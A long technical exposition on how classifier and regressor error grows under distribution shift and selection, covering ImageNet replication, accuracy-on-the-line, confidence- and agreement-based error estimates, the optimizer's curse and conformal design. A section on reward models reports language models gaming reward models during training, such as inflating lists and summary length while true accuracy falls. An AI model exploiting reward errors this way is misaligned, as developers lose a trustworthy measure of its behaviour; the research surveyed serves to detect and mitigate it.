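ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories.

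Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. In percentages, the new accuracy was approximately

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2 \quad \text{(ImageNet)}$$

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \quad \text{(CIFAR-10)}$$

The two accuracies would be equal at 184% on ImageNet and 105% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so no model on either line can satisfy the ceiling claim.

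| Test set | Model | Original error | New error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best on the original images | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet, the best on the original images | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |

The better models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, which Recht and colleagues read as a sign of greater robustness. But these models' error rates grew by a larger factor, so their in-domain test error was proportionally more misleading.

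Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, because they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the rebuilding procedure matched new images to old ones for quality. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points they studied unexplained. Under either explanation, a user would still have met more errors on these images than the original test suggested. The figures cover all the images, so they don't show how many errors a limit on uncertainty would have prevented.

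### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other kinds of shift, using more than 3,000 trained models. They trained many different models on one dataset, measured each model's accuracy in-domain and out-of-domain, and plotted one against the other. The points fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With Φ⁻¹ for this transformation, the line is

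$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

The fit had an R² of 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured in the worst-performing region of the world. Training a model for longer, using more data or changing its settings generally moved it along the line. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with an R² of 0.88 among models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 among those trained from scratch.

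R² measures how closely the models follow a line, not where the line lies. Suppose every model falls exactly on a line with slope *a* = 1 and intercept *b* = −0.5, fitted to probit-transformed accuracies. A model with an in-domain error of 16% then has an out-of-domain error of 31%, and one with 2.3% has 6.7%. In-domain error ranks these models correctly out of domain, but every model's out-of-domain error is higher than its in-domain error. Miller and colleagues also found that their lines differed from the line of equal in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy.

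A user who knew *a* and *b* could estimate a model's out-of-domain error from its in-domain error. But fitting *a* and *b* this way requires labels from the new domain.

### Where the line breaks

In-domain accuracy does not always predict even how models rank out of domain. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-domain accuracy had out-of-domain accuracies ranging from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

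Ho, Vo and colleagues tested 3,000 vision transformer designs in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025). In one family of 1,000 designs, in-domain accuracies on ordinary ImageNet photographs differed by at most 1.06 percentage points, while out-of-domain accuracies on a set of computer-generated images differed by up to 9.79. They conclude that in-domain accuracy isn't a very good indicator of out-of-domain accuracy. The narrow range of in-domain accuracies probably explains part of this, since a trend that is clear between 50% and 95% can disappear within a single point. However, a developer choosing among good models usually faces a similarly narrow range.

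Better in-domain accuracy can also come with worse out-of-domain accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. With more passes, in-domain accuracy tended to rise slightly while accuracy at a hospital not in the training data fell. The pattern was clearer when they also trained classifiers to rely on different features from each other, which produced a wider range of accuracies.

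Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the inverse trend because they compared too narrow a selection of models. When they plotted only the networks retrained for ten passes and combined all ten starting networks, the trend disappeared. They found inverse trends to varying degrees in four of five other datasets.

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, can produce such a trend. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model can improve its in-domain accuracy by relying on the grass, but this lowers its accuracy on photographs of cows on sand.

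Wrong labels can make the problem worse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images after linking the type of object to the region of the world and adding label noise with a probability of 0.5.

| Training labels | Did the models fit every training label? | Relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
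| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | No | Positive but weaker |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |

To fit a wrong label, a model has to use features that are irrelevant to the task. These may do little harm in-domain, but a shift can move many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and predict the positive class when the total is above zero. Suppose *k* irrelevant inputs have weights between τ and *M* in size. The shift moves these inputs against the weights by at least γ on average, with random variation limited by σ. If no point classified as positive has a total above *C*, and *C* is at most *k*τγ, the shift makes each of those points negative with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

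$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

For example, if every irrelevant weight is 0.1 and γ, σ and *C* all equal 1, the guaranteed probability is 15% with 12 irrelevant inputs and 92% with 20. In their simulations, more training data raised in-domain accuracy but, with noisy labels, lowered out-of-domain accuracy because the model had more wrong labels to memorize.

### A dispute about the benchmarks

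Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy fall on a line in so many benchmarks because of how researchers chose those benchmarks. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed the line, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids shortcuts.

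Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with collapsed lungs. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with this condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well in-domain but miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed. A test set from another hospital would not expose the problem if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes.

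The argument undermines the line as evidence that shortcuts are harmless, but it doesn't show how often the correlation behind a shortcut reverses in real use. A benchmark of later images is still relevant to someone applying a satellite-image model to next year's images, whether or not the benchmark tests for shortcuts.

Average accuracy on an out-of-domain benchmark can also rise with in-domain accuracy while accuracy on some of the benchmark's examples falls. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched out-of-domain test sets for examples on which better in-domain models do worse. They used one group of models to choose the examples and another to test the result, so the result could not simply reflect chance differences between particular models.

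| Out-of-domain set | Size of the full set | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets. It was near zero in subsets of the most often misclassified images, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation.

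The search looks for the worst case, so these subsets don't show what a typical user would see. Salaudeen and colleagues called the line "often an artifact" of averaging over different kinds of example in their preprint, but in the published version they claimed only that it can be one. Still, the chest X-ray subset is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and it has a medical pattern. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest.

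### Estimating the new error from confidence

A user without labels can still compare a model's confidence in the two domains. Garg and colleagues, who showed that no such estimate can work for every shift, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence. It has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error and confidences on labelled in-domain points that it did not train on.
2. Choose the cutoff *t* at which the share of those points with confidence below *t* equals the error.
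3. Take the share of new points with confidence below *t* as the estimate of the new error.

With *c*(*X*) for the confidence, the method chooses *t* so that

$$P_{\text{in}}(c(X) < t) = \text{err}_{\text{in}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{err}}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}(c(X) < t)$$

In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 images from each domain:

| Confidence | In-domain images | In-domain errors | New images |
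|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 600 | 30 | 400 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Below 0.7 | 150 | 70 | 300 |

The classifier gets 150 of 1,000 in-domain images wrong, an error of 15%. The confidence cutoff is set at 0.7 because 15% of in-domain images fall below it. Thirty percent of the new images fall below this cutoff, so the estimated error on them is 30%.

The method does not assume that every point below the cutoff is wrong. In-domain, the 80 errors above the cutoff balance the 80 correct answers below it. The estimate is right only if they also balance in the new domain, because

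$$\text{err}_{\text{new}} - \widehat{\text{err}}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}(\text{wrong},\, c \ge t) - P_{\text{new}}(\text{right},\, c < t)$$

The estimate can be wrong even when stability holds, meaning that each confidence band keeps its in-domain error rate. In that case, the new images contain 20 + 60 + 140 = 220 errors, or 22%, so the estimate of 30% is too high. If the error rate in every band doubles, the true error is 44% and the estimate is too low. The estimate is correct if every rate rises by about 36%.

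The rule's result also depends on whether the error rates stay the same or double. If 700 new images pass a confidence limit of 0.7 and the error rates are unchanged, the model misclassifies 80 of them, or 11%, which is below the test error of 15%. If the rates double while the confidences stay the same, it misclassifies 160, or 23%, and the rule gives false reassurance.

### Estimating it from agreement between models

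Two models' labels can be compared without knowing the true ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, where accuracy lies on a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks lies on a similar line. A user can therefore estimate *a* and *b* without labels from the new domain:

1. Train several models on the in-domain data.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two models give the same label in-domain and on the new inputs.
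3. Fit a line to these agreement rates after the probit transformation.
4. Use the line to convert a model's in-domain accuracy into an estimate of its out-of-domain accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84% of in-domain inputs and 69% of out-of-domain inputs, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 93.3%. The line through these points has *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5. For a model with 90% in-domain accuracy, the line gives an estimated out-of-domain accuracy of 78%, so the error rises from 10% in-domain to an estimated 22% out-of-domain.

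This method can correct the ceiling claim, but only if out-of-domain accuracy falls on a line when plotted against in-domain accuracy, and agreement between models follows the same line. As with ensembles in regression, models can also agree because they share a mistake. If they all recognize cows by the grass behind them, agreement can remain high on photographs where they are all wrong.

### A bound instead of an estimate

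Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy, introduced earlier, gives an upper bound on the error. It relies on a critic trained to contradict the classifier only on new inputs. Let *D* be the rate at which the two disagree. If the true labels raise disagreement with the classifier by no more than the critic does, then

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}} \le \text{err}_{\text{in}} + D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{in}} + 4n_{\text{new}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}$$

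The last term accounts for the limited sample of *n*in in-domain points and *n*new new-domain points, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.01, the term adds 3.4 percentage points for 10,000 points from each domain and 10.7 for 1,000. Suppose the in-domain error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of in-domain inputs and 17% of new ones. With 10,000 points from each domain, the bound is 10 + (17 − 2) + 3.4, or about 28%.

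Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, identify one reason the bound is often too loose. Where the two domains overlap, training rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing with the classifier on similar inputs, so the critic can disagree more than necessary. They correct this by training another classifier to tell the two domains apart and giving less weight to disagreement on new inputs that look in-domain.

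The correction assumes that, where the two domains overlap, the classifier's error rate is no higher on new inputs than on in-domain ones. Conditional shift can break this assumption. In the winter air-quality data, for instance, errors were larger even for familiar sensor readings.

Mishra and Liu compared the methods on standard benchmarks, nearly all of them image datasets. The table gives results for classifiers that were not trained to make the two domains look alike. For the two bounds, the critic took the classifier's final outputs as input.

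| Method | Average miss (percentage points) | Cases where the true error was no higher than predicted | Average miss when it was higher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 11.9 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
| Disagreement discrepancy | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
| With the overlap correction | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

Average thresholded confidence was the most accurate, but it underestimated the error in 71% of cases, whereas an unbiased estimate would do so in about half. The disagreement bounds are more useful for someone who wants a ceiling on the error, although they usually overestimate it. The overlap correction tightens the bound, but it failed in about 7% of cases, compared with 1% for the original. When the training was instead designed to make the domains look alike, both bounds held in only about three-quarters of cases.

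### Results across 29 datasets

The broadest comparison is Yu, Li and colleagues' *ODP-Bench* (2025), which covers ten methods, 29 out-of-domain datasets and 1,444 trained models. It scores each method on each dataset by the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true accuracies. A method can therefore score well by ranking the models correctly, even if its error estimates are wrong.

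The table includes a third method, difference of confidences, which uses the change in average confidence between the two domains.

| Dataset | Shift | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
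| CivilComments | Online comments about different groups | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | Women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

Yu and colleagues count a method as effective when its correlation is above 0.7. By that standard, agreement worked on 20 of the 29 datasets, average thresholded confidence on 19 and difference of confidences on 5. The methods did best on artificial corruptions, the shifts that earlier papers tested most often. Agreement failed badly on Camelyon17, where in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy also lack a linear relationship.

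The last two rows show results for a single subgroup in which a shortcut fails. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, and Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn to label blond men as not blond with high confidence. These errors would pass a confidence limit too, so the rule would give false reassurance. The two test sets have only 180 and 661 images, so their exact correlations are uncertain. When Yu and colleagues tested five methods on single categories of another dataset, where no strong shortcut defined the groups, the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79. This suggests that the failure comes from the shortcut rather than from testing a single subgroup.

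The benchmark leaves out methods that train additional models, so it does not cover the disagreement bounds.

### Language models

Developers often adapt a language model to a classification task by training it further on a few labelled examples. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues did this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) with two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on that dataset and seven others. The table shows average accuracies over three runs for three models trained on the SNLI dataset, where guessing scores 50%.

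| Test set | OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | OPT, 30 billion | OLMo2, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 94.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 78.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 74.1% | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 66.4% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 51.4% | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| WNLI | 50.4% | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| ANLI | 50.6% | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 50.6% | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Out-of-domain error exceeded in-domain error in all 21 comparisons, so the ceiling claim fails. For the larger OPT model, error rose from 4% in-domain to 14% on the most similar dataset and about 50% on PAWS. Some of these datasets are deliberately hard. HANS exposes reliance on superficial cues, and the makers of ANLI wrote its examples to fool earlier models. The ranking claim holds up better but has a clear exception. OLMo2 had the highest accuracy in-domain and on five of the other datasets, but the lowest of the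 three models on SciTail.

Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether success on one out-of-domain set predicts success on another. Better models tend to score higher on every test set, so the researchers first removed the effect of in-domain accuracy. They tested each model repeatedly during training and fitted a curve that predicts its accuracy on each out-of-domain set from its in-domain accuracy. If the curve predicts 70% on one set and the model scores 74%, the remainder is +4 points. They then correlated the remainders for each pair of out-of-domain sets.

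The study found no general pattern in how results on different test sets were related. Results on two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger with model size. The study covers one task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the models may have seen some of the test data in earlier training. Even so, a model that does better than expected on one unfamiliar dataset may do worse than expected on the next, so developers need several out-of-domain test sets of different kinds.

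## What happens when the new cases are picked for their predicted scores?

A chemist who has predicted scores for thousands of molecules will usually make only the highest-scoring ones. The rule can fail for molecules chosen this way, even if they all resemble the training data and their predictions have ordinary uncertainty.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 candidates whose true values are all 0. Its errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and it correctly gives every candidate an uncertainty of 1. On a random test set, the mean absolute error is about 0.8. But the highest of 1,000 draws is about 3.2 on average, so the top candidate's expected error is about four times the test error. The average error is about 2.6 for the top ten candidates and 1.75 for the top hundred.

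Because the uncertainties are all equal, any uncertainty limit that accepts a typical candidate also accepts the winner. Ordering and dominance hold, but stability fails because an uncertainty of 1 corresponds to an expected error of 0.8 among all candidates and 3.2 for the winner. A distance check wouldn't help either, because the winner's inputs don't have to be unusual.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decision-makers who rank options by estimated value. In its simplest case, three options have the same true value and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The true value of the top-ranked option then falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall is smaller when the true values differ, because the top-ranked option is more often the best one. It drops to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart.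 These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, which fixed a simulation error. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1.

### Why correct posterior means avoid the bias

Selection causes no average bias if each prediction is a true posterior mean, the expected value of the candidate given the data and a correct prior. The prior describes how true values vary before anyone sees the data. Let θ be a candidate's true value, *m* its posterior mean and *D* the data. If the user chooses candidate *k* using only *D*, then

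$$E[\theta_k - m_k \mid D] = 0$$

This holds for every candidate once *D* is known, so it holds for whichever one the user picks.

With a normal prior, we can see how the correction works. Suppose true values have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each raw estimate *y* equals the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The posterior mean is

$$m = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(y - \mu)$$

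The fraction shrinks each estimate towards the mean. For the 1,000 worthless candidates, μ and τ are both 0, so every prediction becomes 0 and the error disappears. If μ is still 0 but τ and σ are both 1, the highest of 1,000 raw estimates is about 4.6 on average. Shrinkage halves it to 2.3, which is also the winner's average true value. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.71 for every candidate, so the rule holds, with an expected absolute error of 0.56 for both the winner and a typical candidate.

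A wrong prior brings the bias back, and the bias may not show up in the test error. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the user assumes 1. The user then halves every estimate when they should divide it by five. The mean absolute error over all candidates is 0.45, which is better than the 0.56 implied by the stated uncertainty. But the winner is predicted to score about 1.8, and its true value averages 0.7. Its error of 1.1 is more than twice the test error.

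One remedy is to estimate the prior from the candidates themselves. Smith and Winkler used this kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. The shape of the prior also matters. A normal prior shrinks all equally noisy estimates by the same proportion, whether they reflect real breakthroughs or flukes. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a prior that gives each experiment its own variance, so that some estimates shrink less than others. This helps only if large effects are as common as the prior implies.

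Users can look for the bias by plotting true values against predictions for in-domain test points. If the predictions are posterior means, the average true value at each prediction equals the prediction, so the slope is 1. In the wrong-prior example the slope is 0.4. But few test points have predictions as high as the winner's, and the check cannot detect errors that appear only in a new domain. If a model's predictions are too high for a whole family of unfamiliar molecules, that family will fill the top of the list.

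### Searching freely for high scores

Picking the highest-scoring cases from a fixed list can do only limited damage. If the errors are independent and standard normal, the largest error rises only from about 1.5 on average among 10 candidates to 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million. An optimizer that can change the inputs can do more damage, because it can combine many small errors into a large one.

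Suppose a linear model has 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the true outcome is always 0. The coefficients should all be zero, but because of noise in the training data, each is either 0.05 or −0.05. On a test set of random inputs, the coefficient errors mostly cancel, and the root-mean-square error is 0.29. An optimizer that maximizes the prediction sets every input to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its coefficient. The prediction is then 5, so the error is also 5, about 17 times the test error.

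The model's uncertainty is little help in detecting this problem. If the training inputs were uncorrelated, the standard error at the chosen point is only 1.7 times its typical in-domain value. The standard error is the same at every other combination of 1s and −1s, where the actual error is typically about 0.5. Because the optimizer chose its point for its error, a limit on uncertainty cannot separate that point from the others.

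### Feedback in molecular design

Protein engineers often train a model on measured proteins and then use it to propose new ones. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting change in inputs feedback covariate shift. As in ordinary covariate shift, the relation between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same, but here the new inputs depend on the training data. If noise in one measurement makes a family of proteins look better than it is, the model will propose more of that family.

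They extend conformal prediction to this case. To build a 90% interval for a designed protein, the method goes through a grid of possible values and tests each one:

1. Assume that the designed protein has this value, and treat it as another measurement.
2. Leave out each training protein in turn, retrain the model on everything else, including the designed protein, and record the error on the protein left out.
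3. Weight that error by how likely the design procedure, using the retrained model, would be to propose the left-out protein, divided by how likely the training process was to include it.
4. Keep the value if the designed protein's own error is no larger than the 90% quantile of all the weighted errors.

The 90% coverage guarantee requires exact weights, so the user must know how likely the design procedure and the training process each are to produce any given protein. The design procedure must also never propose a protein that the training process could not have produced. The method requires retraining the model many times, although for ridge regression and Gaussian processes, n + 1 models are enough for n training points. Users with plentiful data can avoid the retraining by keeping a separate calibration set, which turns the problem back into ordinary covariate shift.

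Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Every combination had been measured in the laboratory, so they could check any design. They trained on 96 to 384 proteins and sampled designs with a probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), where a larger λ favors high predictions more strongly. For blue fluorescence, coverage was close to the guaranteed 90% and never above 92.4%, but the intervals widened as λ grew. With little training data and a large λ, many intervals contained the entire range of brightness.

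For red fluorescence, average predicted brightness kept rising with λ. But above λ = 2, a design's interval became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of a known parent protein. An engineer who looked only at the predictions would have kept increasing λ.

A second test used over eight million variants of a virus shell that could deliver gene therapy. Almost none of the designs received an infinitely wide interval up to λ = 4, but more than 17% did at λ = 7. Engineers can use the width of the intervals to tell when the search has gone too far from the training data.

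### Reward models

Developers of language models both pick from lists and search freely. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, usually after training on pairs of answers that people have compared. Developers can generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-*n*. They can also use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model's good predictions on the original answers do not guarantee good behaviour on the optimized model's answers. Exploiting errors in the reward model is called reward hacking or overoptimization.

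Ensembles were an early defence. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its preferences, in some tests with 25% of the labels reversed. They compared the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five models.

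When best-of-*n* chose from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final result over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented overoptimization, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, even the two cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

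Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretrained networks that differed only in their random seeds. The 25 models had almost the same in-domain accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretrained networks scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue.

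That variety made ensembles useful. When best-of-*n* used a single reward model to choose summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original language model's summary in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble built on one pretrained network and 90% with an ensemble built on five.

Reinforcement learning still found errors that all members of the ensemble shared. About 8% of the dialogue answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half did. Summaries became twice as long, except when the reward was factual accuracy, in which case they became short and left out numbers. The members all rewarded these patterns, so the errors could not be detected from disagreement among them.

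Recent results follow the same pattern. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less compute, including some whose members share most of one network. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in predicted reward carry over to the true reward if the reward model is close to the true reward on average, and that averaging several models can bring it closer. But averaging doesn't remove errors the models share. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward when ensemble members or human raters disagree. This cut reward hacking by 93.6% in grid worlds, which are far simpler than language.

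*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble of four language models, each from a different developer, that judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was their average log-probability of answering "Yes". One judge was the model in training, and the other three did not change. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Training against several judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent reward hacking.

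Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble can help with best-of-*K*. Suppose *J* judges have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ and an average correlation of ρ. Apart from any constant offset, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)\ln K}$$

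With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 32 answers, the bound is 2.6 for one judge and 2.0 for five. Even an unlimited number of judges would lower it only to 1.9. Searching 1,024 answers instead of 32 doubles the logarithm of the number of answers, which raises the bound by 41%. In one test, four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

They then had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and scored the answers with every combination of five judges. For about 37% of the 120 problems reserved for testing, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Picking the answer with the highest average score from all five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The five-judge average also overstated the chosen answer's quality less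 than single judges did. Lowering an answer's score when the judges disagreed was not detectably better than simple averaging.

This was a hard test for the judges, because only 3% of the answers were correct. Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify a limit on the overstatement, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs. Their guarantees also don't cover reinforcement learning in which the language model keeps adapting to the judges' errors.

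### A search for extreme work functions

Selecting materials by their predicted scores can work when it is combined with a domain check and more accurate calculations. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues looked for surfaces with a work function, the energy needed to remove an electron, below 2 electronvolts (eV) or above 6 eV. Their random forest was trained on 58,332 surfaces with calculated work functions. Its mean absolute error was 0.10 eV on a random split and 0.12 eV on materials absent from the training data.

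The forest did far worse in a test closer to searching for record values. When the researchers trained it only on surfaces with values between 2 and 10 eV and tested it on surfaces outside that range, the error was 1.87 eV. The actual search was easier than this test because the final model had also trained on the extreme surfaces.

The forest made predictions for about 11 million surfaces, and 95% of them passed the kernel-density domain check, so selection depended almost entirely on the predictions. Meng and colleagues took about 20,000 surfaces with extreme predictions and used a second model to move their atoms into more realistic positions, because the forest had been trained on surfaces with atoms fixed in place. They then predicted the work functions again. Of 4,100 surfaces from one database with initial predictions above 5.8 eV, only 377 stayed above that level.

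Finally, they calculated the work functions of about 1,520 surfaces with a slower quantum-mechanical method:

| Target | Surfaces calculated | Surfaces that met the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 eV | 705 | 209 | 30% |
| Above 6 eV | 815 | 227 | 28% |

The shares are low partly because the researchers also calculated surfaces predicted to fall just short of the targets, up to 2.2 eV at the low end and down to 5.8 eV at the high end. But 322 of the low candidates had predictions of 2 eV or less, and only 209 surfaces met the low target, so at least 113 of those 322, or 35%, missed it. Even an unbiased model would produce some misses, because a surface predicted to be just below 2 eV will often turn out to be just above it.

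The errors at the low end were roughly symmetric around zero, so selection had caused no obvious bias there, possibly because a random forest averages training outcomes, which pulls extreme predictions towards the middle much as shrinkage does. At the high end, the forest overpredicted some surfaces by a wide margin, and selecting for high predictions favours errors in that direction. About 80% of the calculated values in both groups agreed with the predictions within their error bars, which included an allowance of 0.1 eV for the calculation itself. A normal distribution would put 68% within one standard deviation, so the forest's uncertainties were broadly adequate even for the selected surfaces.
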